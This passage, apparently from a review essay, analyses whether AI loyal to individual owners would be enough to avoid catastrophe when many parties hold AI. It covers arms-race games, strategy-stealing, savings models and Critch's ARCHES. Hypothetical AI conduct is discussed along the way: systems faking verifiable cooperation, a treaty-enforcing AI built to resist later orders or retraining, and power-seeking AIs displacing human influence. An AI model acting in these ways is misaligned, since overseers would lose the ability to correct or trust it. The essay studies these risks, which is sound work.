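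Another commenter asked Shulman about a version in which loyal but mediocre military AIs persuade their leaders in good faith to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need to, or would, delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He thought bargaining between loyal AIs might still end in mutual destruction, but that the leaders shouldn't on average be surprised, because their advisers would have given them calibrated forecasts. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it calls 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time.) This assurance is weaker than it may seem, because two leaders in the middle column of the table can each know that there is a 1-in-121 chance of collision and accept it.

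Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence with a smaller penalty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. In the calculation, *p* is then the loss of the project instead of the country, and *q* is the chance that rivals notice in time and succeed. This form of deterrence doesn't require a treaty or an AI adviser, so if it worked, it would support the view that states can manage AI by ordinary means more than it would support the sufficiency claim. Loyal AI could strengthen it by helping states detect each other's projects, or weaken it by helping them hide their own.

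Shulman's case probably depends more on the number of parties than on anything else. He said that things could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers in AI or in weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could block them. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) thinks that people can solve alignment for systems that follow one person's intent, but he fears what would happen if such systems spread. After discussing the question with readers, he concluded that humanity could survive human-controlled superintelligences if there were only a handful, held by a few governments.

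Simple arithmetic supports him. If each holder of such a system has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of using it disastrously, the yearly risk is about 3 per cent with three holders. It is almost 9 per cent with nine, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, and 63 per cent with a hundred. Honest advice to each holder would lower the 1 per cent, but it would have to lower it a great deal to make up for a hundred holders. A few powers could instead agree to stop the spread, which is the sort of agreement Shulman expects, but they would have to do so before the technology became cheap.

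### AI systems that design their own cooperation

The second argument starts from the possibility that loyal AI systems are bad at dealing with one another. Kosoy put it to Critch in 2021, after restating his position as she understood it. Making an AI more loyal makes it somewhat less capable, so in a competitive market, systems that can't cooperate give up loyalty for capability, which ends in catastrophe. Systems that can cooperate agree to stay loyal, and these agreements also help the companies involved. Developers would therefore want cooperative AI if they knew how to build it, so researchers should work that out now.

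Kosoy thought this had merit but missed a shortcut. People who have solved alignment for one user and one system can ask that system, even if it is uncooperative, to design a cooperative one. An uncooperative AI also has an incentive to modify itself into a cooperative one if it sees even a small chance that its peers will do the same. She concluded that it was only plausible that the problem of cooperation reduces to single/single alignment, and said the question definitely needed more research.

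The original race shows why even a small probability might be enough. Suppose Alder's AI changes itself to pause only with systems it can verify have made the same change, and to race against all others, because rivals could exploit an AI that always paused. Against an unchanged rival it still scores 1, as it would have without the change. Against a changed rival it scores 3. It therefore gains 2 whenever it meets another changed system and loses nothing otherwise, so if the change takes few resources, it is worth making for almost any chance of meeting one. Game theorists call a stable arrangement of this general kind, in which each party submits a program that can read the other's, a program equilibrium, and it needs no court or penalty to enforce it.

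It does need reliable verification. A system that looked changed but raced anyway would score 4 and leave Alder with 0, 1 less than Alder would have got by racing. The change is then worthwhile only if fakes are less than twice as common as genuine cases, and every rival has a reason to produce fakes, because a successful one scores 4. Christiano's 2018 worry about cover projects applies here too, since Birch could show Alder's AI a cooperative program and run a different one. More capable AI might be better at both inspecting code and disguising it.

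Two AIs that can make binding deals can still fail to agree on which deal to make. Alder's AI might commit to pausing only if Birch gives Alder 1 point, while Birch's might commit to the reverse. Either deal would leave both companies better off than racing, but the commitments are incompatible, so the two systems would race. In the discussion of Critch's 2020 post, Kosoy had written that any sufficiently capable AI might automatically be good at coordination problems, but that nothing guaranteed it.

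A commenter on the 2021 post thought the two abilities would probably rise together, at least for some designs. The commenter imagined two systems that care nine parts about human values and one part about controlling resources, and that were trained to play equilibrium strategies against each other. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition, they make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is almost aligned. But an AI that plans by predicting what a human would approve of wouldn't play that strategy, since no human would approve of the result. The commenter added that systems bad at bargaining would also be worse at gaining resources, and so presumably less able to do damage. This holds only if their weakness shows up before people put them in charge of something important.

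In the plainest version of the argument, a commenter asked Critch why one of the automated chief executives in his story, or several of them reasoning independently, wouldn't warn its board about the coming problems, propose a coordination scheme, and then broker a deal with the other companies. The commenter thought many of those companies would be looking for such a scheme themselves, and asked why fairly well-aligned systems wouldn't develop the bargaining methods that Critch wanted people to research now. Christiano asked something similar about an aligned chief executive that could see a disaster coming. He granted that the AI systems, like the humans, might not see the danger, but found it hard to say why they wouldn't.

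In the race above, this executive brokers the treaty, and it can succeed only if the companies are free to sign. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one reason boards might fail to reach a deal, or never start negotiating. An agreement between Alder and Birch to hold back a product for six months could look like a cartel to a competition authority, however good the reason. A loyal AI would presumably advise the companies to ask the government for an exemption, and the plan would then depend on the government granting it.

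Asking an uncooperative AI to design cooperative AI is also circular. The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of ways intent-aligned systems could fall into conflict includes failures of cooperative capability and failures to understand what their overseers want from cooperation. An AI with the second failing might design a very effective negotiator that pursues the wrong settlement. This circularity doesn't rule out the approach, since a poor negotiator can still be an excellent programmer, and its principal can test the result. But testing takes time, and Kosoy herself suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start if they had to share the world with unaligned ones.

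Shulman agreed with the second argument, and it led him to doubt that present technical work on multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI systems that interact) was particularly helpful. He thought, in part, that aligned systems could do that work once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems came earlier, between humans who were still developing the technology. This timing limits both arguments. Alder and Birch have to decide whether to skip the tests before either has an adviser it can trust, since the tests are how they would find out whether to trust it.

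### Agreement by merging

Wei Dai suggested in 2019 that AI systems would probably be able to coordinate far more easily than people, for example by merging, which human minds can't do. Two AIs whose goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, could build a new AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions and hand it everything they control.

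In the original race, a merged AI that weighs Alder and Birch equally would add up their scores. The total would be 6 if both companies pause, 4 if only one races and 2 if both race, so the AI would have both pause. It wouldn't need inspectors, because no second party could cheat. Agreeing on the weights is the hard part. If Alder's AI bargained its way to more than three-quarters of the total weight, the merged AI would have Alder race while Birch pauses. That outcome is efficient, but Birch would have done better by racing, so its AI should never accept those weights.

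A merger of this kind is in tension with the loyalty that was supposed to produce it. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* includes a milder version, in which American and Chinese systems together design a new AI that puts enforcing a treaty ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The treaty is credible because neither government can change the AI's priorities, but this also means that the AI is not intent-aligned with a government that wants something the treaty forbids. Principals could still knowingly choose this, as people do when they sign contracts they can't later cancel. But they would have to trust the systems that designed the enforcer, and they would have only one chance to get it right.

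Discussing Dai's idea with Critch in 2021, Christiano gave a reason why merging might spread even among parties that would rather not merge. If the producer and the user of some research have different values, the producer may restrict access while they bargain, whereas a group with shared values can pass the research around freely and gain an advantage. Critch saw a warning in this, because the aims that are easiest to share may be simple ones, such as maximising production, that leave out most of what people care about. Easy coordination is also just as useful to AI systems that aren't loyal to anyone. Kosoy had remarked in the earlier discussion that if alignment turns out to be flawed, it might be better for the AIs to be bad at coordinating.

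## The argument that aligned AI preserves each party's influence

Christiano has also defended a route to a good future that depends less on agreement than a treaty does, since a treaty works only if both Alder and Birch sign it. He argues that an owner with a loyal AI can compete as hard as anyone else and decide later what to do with the winnings. Owners would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with, and so would the things they care about. He offers this as an answer to the common fear that, if AI systems compete fiercely enough, anyone who spends effort on something other than winning will lose, and concern for human life will eventually disappear.

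### Matching a rival's strategy

Christiano set out the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor had argued that people could then divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence. Each of the 100 equal competitors should expect 1 per cent of the influence over the long-run future, so people should expect 99 per cent in total.

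The argument depends on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, as they can with money. People need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

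The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) compares that proof with Christiano's use of the term. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If it called for a square she already held, she could play anywhere else, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

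Christiano imagines a loyal AI using whatever method of finding plans its rival uses, rather than watching the rival and copying its moves. He assumes that a good plan for filling the future with paperclips can be turned into a good plan for gaining flexible influence.

Real rivalries lack some features that the proof relies on. In the version of the race where both companies are ruined if both race, Alder can't answer Birch's commitment to race by making the same commitment. Secrecy is another difficulty. One critic pointed out that if a hidden group with an unaligned AI could wipe everyone else out, the other 99 per cent would not know they had an opponent.

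Even where the assumption holds, it only protects each party's share of the future, and the total can still be smaller than it could have been. When Alder and Birch both race in the original game, each keeps its share relative to the other but scores 1, whereas each would have scored 3 if both had paused. Christiano expected groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, though he acknowledged that bargaining failures might prevent it. In the AXRP interview he told Filan, the host, that a civilisation run largely by AI systems might face its own coordination problems and end up in a nuclear war. He saw this as a risk for the civilisation that humanity becomes, and in some sense not one for people today to deal with.

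### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano offered the assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. One is that alignment may be too hard, in which case an unaligned AI would use its thinking for its own ends while people had no comparable AI to think for them. Organisations have a similar problem, because it is easier to build one that pursues something measurable, such as profit, than one that pursues what its members really want.

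Other exceptions come from human weaknesses. People need food and air, so an AI that needs neither can threaten them with a war that would harm it much less. Clever arguments can change people's minds, and some values may be easier to argue for than others. People also want things besides long-run influence, so they may refuse a winning strategy because it is cruel, or use resources to live well now. Christiano suggested handling impatience by counting only people's preferences about the long term. On this view, unaligned AI might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the future, but the advantage wouldn't keep growing. Wei Dai thought this too glib, because if people would wish, on reflection, that they had given the long term more weight, even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

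Three of the eleven exceptions are failures of coordination:

- **Threats.** A party can threaten to destroy things that others value. The outcome then depends partly on who would mind the destruction more, as well as on who has more resources.
- **Recklessness.** A party that cares little about extinction can take risks that everyone shares. Christiano thought this a small problem, since causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Dai replied that some people do want to end all life, for instance to end suffering, and Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.
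- **Unity.** Agents with a simple common aim may find it easier to act together than people who disagree about what a good life is.

If every powerful AI is intent-aligned, as the sufficiency claim supposes, many of the other exceptions matter less. Alder and Birch both have loyal AI advisers, and the people who run both companies need air. But either company can still make threats or take reckless risks, and the advisers would have to prevent these through negotiation.

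Christiano thought the assumption was mostly true. A later reviewer praised his post as even-handed but thought the same list showed that the assumption was mostly false, because an unaligned force would have enough advantages to gain influence out of proportion to its resources.

Dai's deepest objection was to the kind of loyalty Christiano proposed, in which AI serves people's fairly immediate wishes, including their wish to stay in control. Christiano thought this safer than AI that pursues a long-term goal for them. Dai compared the result to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. He might know that the opponent was taking up better positions, but he could respond only by handing every decision to an AI that played directly to win. Christiano replied that the wishes he had in mind could be as broad as acquiring influence for later use, and that an AI which understood the argument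 for doing so would gather the same resources as its rivals. This reply is reasonable when the user knows which kinds of resource will matter, but weaker when only the AI can tell, because the user then has to trust its judgement without being able to check it.

### What it costs to save less than others

In the 2021 discussion with Critch, Christiano estimated how quickly someone with aims other than growth would fall behind. He wrote that if the average saving rate is 99 per cent and his own is 95 per cent, his share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

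He didn't show his working, but a simple model produces this kind of estimate. Suppose everyone lives on the return from their wealth and earns the same rate of return, *r*. Someone who saves a fraction *s* of that income has wealth that grows at rate *rs*. If the average saving rate stays at *S*, the whole economy grows at rate *rS*. By the time the economy has grown by a factor *G*, this person's wealth has grown by *G*^(*s*/*S*), so their share has changed by a factor of

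*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1).

With *s* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.99, the exponent is about −0.04, and 10,000-fold growth leaves 0.69 of the original share, a loss of about 31 per cent, not half. Halving the share would take roughly 28 million-fold growth or a saving rate of about 91.5 per cent. On a harsher reading, people spend 5 per cent of everything they own, not just of their income, each time the economy doubles. That leaves 0.58 of the share, which is closer to Christiano's figure. On the simpler model, his mistake overstated the loss and so made his case look weaker than it was.

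The table shows how much of their original share different savers keep when the average saving rate is 99 per cent.

| Saving rate | After 10,000-fold growth | After 100 million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 48% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

The argument is strong for people who save nearly everything and very weak for people who spend half their income, even though that would be frugal by today's standards. Anyone who saves less than the average eventually loses almost all their influence. Christiano argued that the loss is slow. At 10 per cent growth a year, a 10,000-fold expansion takes about a century.

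He also thought that human safety and today's quality of life would require little spending. This supports his argument more than the table implies, because the table assumes that spending rises in step with income. If a household with wealth *w* instead earns a return *r* and spends a fixed amount *c* each year, its wealth after *t* years is (*w* − *c*/*r*)*e*^(*rt*) + *c*/*r*, while the wealth of someone who spends nothing grows by a factor of *e*^(*rt*). Relative to that person's wealth, the household's wealth falls towards a fraction 1 − *c*/(*rw*) of its starting level, where *c*/(*rw*) is the share of its starting income that it spends. A household that spends 5 per cent of its income at the start and never raises its spending therefore loses 5 per cent of its relative wealth in total, however large the economy becomes.

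But if the household's needs exceed its income from the start, it runs down its wealth and ends with nothing. People who live on wages and own little would be in that position if AI took over their work, unless somebody supported them. So the model can show that owners of capital keep their influence, but not that everyone does.

### Unequal returns, taxes and war

The model also assumes equal returns. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster than that of the poor, partly because the rich save more but mainly because large fortunes earn higher returns, since they cost less per dollar to manage. If someone's return is *r* and the average return is *R*, the exponent in the formula becomes *rs*/(*RS*) − 1. A person who saves at the same rate as everyone else but earns a tenth less keeps only 40 per cent of their share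 after 10,000-fold growth. If that person also saves 95 per cent instead of 99, they keep 28 per cent.

If a loyal AI earns its owner a tenth less than a disloyal one would, the effect is the same as a tenth lower return. This is why the cost of alignment matters so much to Christiano's argument. He thought the overhead of achieving human values was extremely low unless aligning a single AI with a single user turned out to be hard.

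Patel summarised the outlook after full automation as ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors eventually controlling all the galaxies. This is an economic argument, not an experimental test, but it casts doubt on the idea that loyal AI would preserve everyone's share. A small investor's AI may be perfectly loyal and still earn less because it has less to invest.

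Taxes could keep low savers' share of wealth from shrinking. Christiano noted that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than his example requires. In that example, the share held by someone who saves 95 per cent shrinks at about 4 per cent of the economy's growth rate. If the economy grows 10 per cent a year, a yearly transfer to that saver worth 0.4 per cent of their wealth would keep the share constant.

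Low-tax countries might gradually outgrow the rest, but Christiano thought this would happen even more slowly, and that the losses would be tiny compared with typical losses from war. Trammell and Patel worry more about tax competition. They claim that little short of a worldwide progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to their essay, lists international coordination and the question of who really pays a tax among the issues that complicate the debate. A global tax would need a treaty, so on their view influence stays evenly spread only if countries can agree on one.

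War is a bigger gap in the argument, because the saving model assumes that property is secure. Christiano thought competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights, a race into space, or war between blocs with high and low saving rates. He said agreements to prevent such wars, perhaps negotiated by aligned machines, deserved more thought. A bloc whose share had slipped from half to 45 per cent would still be rich in peacetime, but it might lose everything in a war.

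### Whether small advantages add up

Critch agreed that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run. He disagreed about the early years, when many powerful AI systems would be competing without agreed limits. He expected fairly short-sighted entities that seek only power to overtake the rest then, because their creators had failed to bargain. In his view, most of the extra resources needed to preserve human values would go to coordination.

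In Critch's illustration, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a group within A starts to favour efficient business over those values. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it. The group makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B, which then lets a similar group grow within B. Each advantage is too small to alarm a regulator, but Critch argued that they are not tiny once they accumulate.

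Whether the power-seekers' advantages accumulate fast enough depends on how large they are. Suppose power-seekers start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows at 10.4 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 10 per cent. When the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the power-seekers hold about 1.4 per cent of the total. They would reach half only after the others' wealth had grown by a factor of about 10^50. At 15 per cent a year, they would reach half after the others' wealth had grown about 10,000-fold. Critch's argument therefore requires either a large early advantage or one that grows as the power-seekers gain ground.

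Critch proposed that when people in culture B want more influence, their easiest option may be to invest in the power-seekers or copy them. That makes power-seekers more common, and because they share a simple aim, they can cooperate with each other more easily than the original cultures can. He was relying on Dai's point that groups with the same values coordinate better.

Christiano accepted that the power-seekers would have an advantage once copying them had become the best way to gain influence, but he asked how they would reach that position. People who want human flourishing can also invest in future influence, so he saw no clear reason why they would do worse than people who want power for its own sake. He also doubted that firms in different countries would cooperate just because they were all producing as much as they could, since an American manufacturer that gave its insights to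 Chinese competitors would lose to one that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less whenever it benefited both, but Christiano's model of ordinary trade already allows for that.

Critch said he would collect the main confusions into a later post, and the exchange ended without agreement. Considering growth alone, Christiano had the stronger argument, since Critch never explained why the power-seekers would start with a large lead. But in Critch's scenario, a modest lead for culture A is enough to frighten culture B into following, so the power-seekers don't need to own half the world. The saving model doesn't address this threat, because it assumes that no one can use a lead to coerce anyone else.

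### Rivals who only want to win

Shulman made an earlier argument, which Christiano cited in 2021, about the most extreme form of the problem. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed and create the happy lives afterwards. Carrying the instructions for this might slow their probes by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The argument works partly because the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, and without that limit even so small a difference in speed would eventually be decisive.

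The economist Robin Hanson accepted the reasoning but said the strategy required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. His example is the purest form of the saving argument, because the Eudaimonians save nearly everything until the race is over.

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a rival like the Locusts might still win. Such a rival might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even for paperclips, would think this a waste, so two paperclip-makers caught in such a race could both gain by agreeing to slow down. But the Locusts don't mind the waste, so others have nothing to offer them in exchange for stopping. Carlsmith also listed more ordinary advantages, such as being willing to lie or steal,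 and having no interest in reflecting on whether one's strategy is cruel.

How much such rivals could take depends on whether a civilisation can defend what it has settled using few resources. One commenter on the talk put the chance that it can at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving the Locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith was more sceptical of confident claims about warfare in space.

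The usual remedy is to prevent anyone from creating such agents or to keep them from growing powerful. Carlsmith found this frightening because it might require close control over reproduction, technology and settlement, and those in control might use that power badly. The parties would also have to bargain over a ban. Loyal advisers could help their principals agree on one while everyone still wants it, but once somebody has built a Locust, enforcers would have to be strong enough to defeat it.

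## The critique from many humans delegating to many AIs

Much of the case for loyal AI advisers developed in reply to Critch, who had set out his objection in two pieces from 2020. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which he and Krueger released at the end of May, covers 29 directions for technical research and how each could lower or raise the risk of human extinction. In a post of 19 November, Critch rated ten existing areas of AI research, mainly by how much they help with existential safety. One section of the post is headed "AI alignment is inadequate for AI existential safety", and he said this concern was about half his motive for writing.

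### Delegation instead of alignment

Earlier research agendas mostly asked how to align an AI system with a person, while ARCHES asks how people can safely delegate tasks to AI systems. Critch and Krueger preferred the word "delegate" partly because it keeps attention on the people who hand over a task and stay responsible for it, and partly because it still makes sense when there are many people and many systems. It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person. But if ten companies own ten systems, "aligned" could mean that each system serves its own company, or that the ten together produce a result the companies want. The sufficiency claim is that the first leads to the second, and using the same word for both makes it easy to assume the claim without arguing for it.

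Critch and Krueger count an AI technology as misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. They worry most about "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop even if everyone agreed to try. Such an AI need not be superintelligent, since a system that copied itself quickly enough might qualify, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal. Because people can live only in a narrow range of conditions, they expect most unstoppable changes to the planet to be fatal to humanity unless somebody takes great care. Many systems can also be prepotent together when none of them is alone, and in that case no single company is responsible for taking that care.

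ARCHES bases safe delegation on three human abilities: understanding what a system will do, telling it what to do, and taking back control if things go wrong. Each is harder to define for a group. In a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch asked whether a committee understands a system once every member does, or only once the members can also hold a productive meeting about it. Alder's directors might each understand their adviser and still fail to agree on when to switch it off.

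### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

ARCHES explains that a safe way of shutting down one AI system may be dangerous when a hundred systems use it at once, just as one doctor can safely take a day off sick but all the doctors in a hospital can't do so on the same day. Shutting down only some of the systems can also be dangerous, as it would be if pilots kept taking off after air traffic controllers had stopped work. In either case, testing each system on its own would find nothing wrong. A single owner of all the systems could at least test them together. When they belong to rivals, testing the combination may be nobody's job, and the rivals may refuse to share what the test requires.

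Incentives are a separate difficulty, because people can fully understand the collective situation and still make it worse. Critch's example in the interview was pollution. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, and each one who drives gains 10 points but does 0.01 points of harm to every resident, including the driver. Driving leaves a resident 9.99 points better off whatever the others do, but if everyone drives, each resident gains 10 points and loses 100. An AI assistant loyal to one resident and unable to influence the others should tell her to drive. Critch thinks human extinction is most likely to happen this way, through side effects of interactions between systems that different people designed for different purposes.

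Critch also described trying to see a neurologist during the Covid pandemic. The patient, the doctor, the person who books appointments and the insurer could each have checked that the insurance would pay, and none of them wanted the patient to go without care. When a large bill arrives, no one person is at fault. Critch expects AI companies to work hard to prevent accidents that are plainly their responsibility, because people will otherwise be angry with them. He fears failures where responsibility is split among three companies, or among countries.

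The pollution and insurance examples don't support his conclusion equally well. A loyal assistant could fix the insurance problem with a phone call, because everybody involved would welcome the fix. In the polluted town, nobody gains by being the only one to stop polluting, so the residents need an enforceable agreement. The more the dangers from AI resemble the insurance problem, the more loyal advisers can do about them without a treaty.

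Agreements are harder to reach when people differ about how much risk to accept. Critch pointed out that some people would take a 1 per cent chance of dying to double their lifespan, while others would be horrified by the idea. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this, since both groups may agree on the odds.

Using AI systems in large numbers also matters when the systems don't interact. Critch calculated that if people use some kind of AI system a million times, and want to be just 55 per cent sure that no use leads to disaster, they need to be about 99.99994 per cent sure that each use is safe. This is a good reason to demand extraordinary reliability, but it calls for more work on single systems, so it gives little support to the view that research should move on to groups.

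### How progress on loyalty could bring the danger forward

Critch and Krueger call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society, and expect research on one-to-one delegation to help researchers understand the harder cases. But they think deploying the results could do harm. If a breakthrough makes systems loyal to individual owners, companies will release many such systems, and their designers won't have accounted for how the systems and owners interact. ARCHES lists other possible side effects. Developers may race harder once they feel able to control what they build, people may lose skills that they hand over to machines, and methods that work on weak systems may create false confidence. For example, switching off a faulty machine stops being a workable plan once the machine runs the food supply.

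In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch put the timing problem more sharply. He said a company can't sell a powerful system that won't do what customers ask, so it will release the system as soon as it solves this problem. He compared his warning to the one alignment researchers had given people building more capable AI, that they would run out of time to make it safe. His warning to alignment researchers was that their success would use up the time left to solve problems among many parties.

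The race between Alder and Birch shows how this could happen. With the scores used earlier, both companies pause if each one that races adds a 10 per cent risk of ruining both, and both race if each adds only 5 per cent. So if alignment researchers halve the danger from 10 per cent to 5, the chance of disaster rises from zero to nearly 10 per cent. Further progress lowers it again, and if researchers removed the danger completely, the race would only waste effort. Partial progress does harm in this example only because managers judge the original risk correctly. Overconfident managers would have raced at 10 per cent too, with a combined risk of 19 per cent, so halving the danger would have helped them.

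In an exchange about making AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, Christiano also questioned Critch's assumption that companies release a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. On that assumption, better methods mostly bring the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company scores reliability and speed out of 10 and releases when the scores add up to 12. If its system scores 5 for reliability, it has to wait until speed reaches 7. A method that raises reliability to 7 lets it release at a speed of 5, so the product arrives earlier and is also more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could roughly treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. Companies have sold chatbots they knew sometimes invented facts, so any fixed standard must be fairly low.

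### The scores for research areas

The table shows how helpful Critch rated each area for existential safety and the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems to which he thought it applied. He called his scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Simplest arrangement | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | No human, one AI | 1/10 |
| Preference learning (teaching AI what people want) | One human, one AI | 1/10 |
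| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No human, several AIs | 2/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making agents) | No human, one AI | 3/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | One human, one AI | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | One human, one AI | 6/10 |
| Fairness | Several humans, one AI | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Several humans, one AI | 7/10 |
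| Interpretability (making AI reasoning understandable) | One human, one AI | 8/10 |
| Accountability for what AI systems do | Several humans, several AIs | 8/10 |

Critch's scores depend on more than the number of parties. He rated interpretability at 8, although it can start with one person and one system, because institutions cooperate more easily when they can see how each other's AI works. He rated multi-agent reinforcement learning at only 2 because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on cooperation among such machines might help them cooperate without people.

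Preference learning scored lowest partly because advertisers and technology companies will pay for it anyway. Critch extended this judgement to alignment research in general. He thought alignment research was mainly useful for teaching researchers how to think, since progress in it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties on their use. He also mentioned that alignment might help with existential safety as a metaphor for steering AI's effects on the whole world or as a tool for governing the world directly, but he found both uses problematic.

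Christiano replied that the standard argument for alignment work is more direct than either. AI systems may end up pursuing things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. This is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do. He asked whether Critch thought developers would gain that control anyway, thought they would wait for it before deploying anything, or thought other risks were larger.

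Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Christiano on AXRP, made a similar point. People may want powerful AI for useful work or to help them regulate other AI, and it may be very hard to build one that doesn't pursue the wrong goal. He therefore called alignment solutions "necessary, but not sufficient" for existential safety. Critch could agree and still keep his scores, because they measure what an additional researcher can contribute, which may be little in a necessary field if enough people already work on it.

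Much therefore depends on whether industry will solve alignment without extra help. Shah, summarising the post for his newsletter, estimated a 10 per cent risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if nobody intervened for the sake of the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because he, too, saw strong incentives to get alignment right. He suggested that he and Critch might therefore agree about alignment and differ mostly about governance, where he was far more optimistic. This seems likely, since Critch's later estimate for cultures gradually giving up control was also at least 10 per cent. Shah could attribute most of the risk to alignment without thinking alignment especially dangerous, as long as he expected ordinary governance to handle the rest.

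### Governance demands

Critch proposed instead that researchers prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, certain effects on society. Examples are "AI should be fair" and "AI should not lead to human extinction". Researchers would anticipate a demand likely to arise in the next ten to thirty years, then publish methods that go some way towards meeting it. This would legitimise the demand, because lawmakers are more willing to require something that looks achievable, and companies would then use the methods to fulfil it. A company can plausibly tell a regulator that a demand is impossible to meet if the solution is ten years of research away, but this is much harder if the solution already exists. Critch warned researchers against exaggerating how complete their solutions were.

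In the race, this could mean inventing inspections that protect trade secrets before anyone needs the inspections, so that a government could require them or Birch could ask for them in a treaty.

He compared AI with drug development, where a company needs authorisation to create synthetic viruses, has to follow standard safety procedures, and must let outsiders check that it does. In 2020 nobody imposed comparable rules on private AI laboratories. A commenter who had worked for a maker of medical equipment drew the opposite lesson from a similar comparison. Regulators of medical equipment require companies to document how they develop and test a product, and can keep it off the market if the records aren't good enough. Regulators could require the same of AI companies without any new research, so a lack of technical methods probably wasn't what held regulation back. This reply is strong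 where regulators want paperwork and audits, but weaker where auditors have to judge what a very capable system will do, since they may have no reliable test to ask for.

Another reader accepted Critch's goal but thought it weakened the case for his lowest scores. Most demands will be for a system with some loosely defined property, such as not deceiving people. To meet them, developers have to train a system towards that property and check that it holds in new situations. Both are problems studied in preference learning and robustness research. Critch might say that companies will do this work themselves, but they have less reason to do it for properties their customers don't pay for.

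A third reader worried that Critch treated demands for accountability as good by default, when regulators often end up protecting established companies from competitors. Critch disagreed with much of this analysis but shared the hope that researchers would concentrate on legitimate demands.

### Stronger individuals in a more complicated society

Critch rated social choice highly because he expected society to become more complicated and harder to understand after an "alignment revolution", in which powerful AI that serves individual customers spreads widely. Events would also move too quickly for people to monitor. Algorithms would then have to hold other algorithms to account, and somebody would have to decide what rules they enforce. Critch thought leaving this question to future AI was "a terrible idea", because people who hadn't worked on it themselves couldn't tell whether the answers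 were reasonable.

Christiano didn't see why this called for a different kind of research. If people can't keep track of a complicated society, they need AI that represents their interests in understanding and changing it, and building such AI again means getting one system to serve one person. He also said it wasn't clear what Critch expected to go wrong once existing institutions had their own AI. A legislature with loyal AI, for instance, might keep up with an economy that runs on loyal AI.

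Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome closer. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, meaning that outsiders could inspect them and see that they were beneficial and fair. Without this, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing. A perfectly aligned system might notice the problem and rebuild itself to reassure outsiders, since its owner would benefit. But Critch preferred that systems be built that way from the start, and thought this necessary to bring existential risk below about 3 per cent, or 1 per cent.

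This bears on the sufficiency claim because loyalty and openness can conflict. Alder may want its adviser to keep secrets, but Birch can't rely on promises from an adviser it can't inspect. Alder would benefit from allowing inspection if a treaty required it, so a loyal adviser would recommend doing so. Whether the adviser can still be made inspectable at that stage is partly a technical question. If it can't, Critch's position is stronger.

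He generalized the argument in a 2024 post, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. He addressed it to researchers hoping to find a technical field that helps humanity regardless of how other people use the results, and argued that no field does, including alignment and safety research. Christiano's case for alignment survives this argument because it includes a simple social model, in which developers don't want their systems to do things that nobody wants. The case for the sufficiency claim needs a model that also covers what rival owners will do with systems that obey them.

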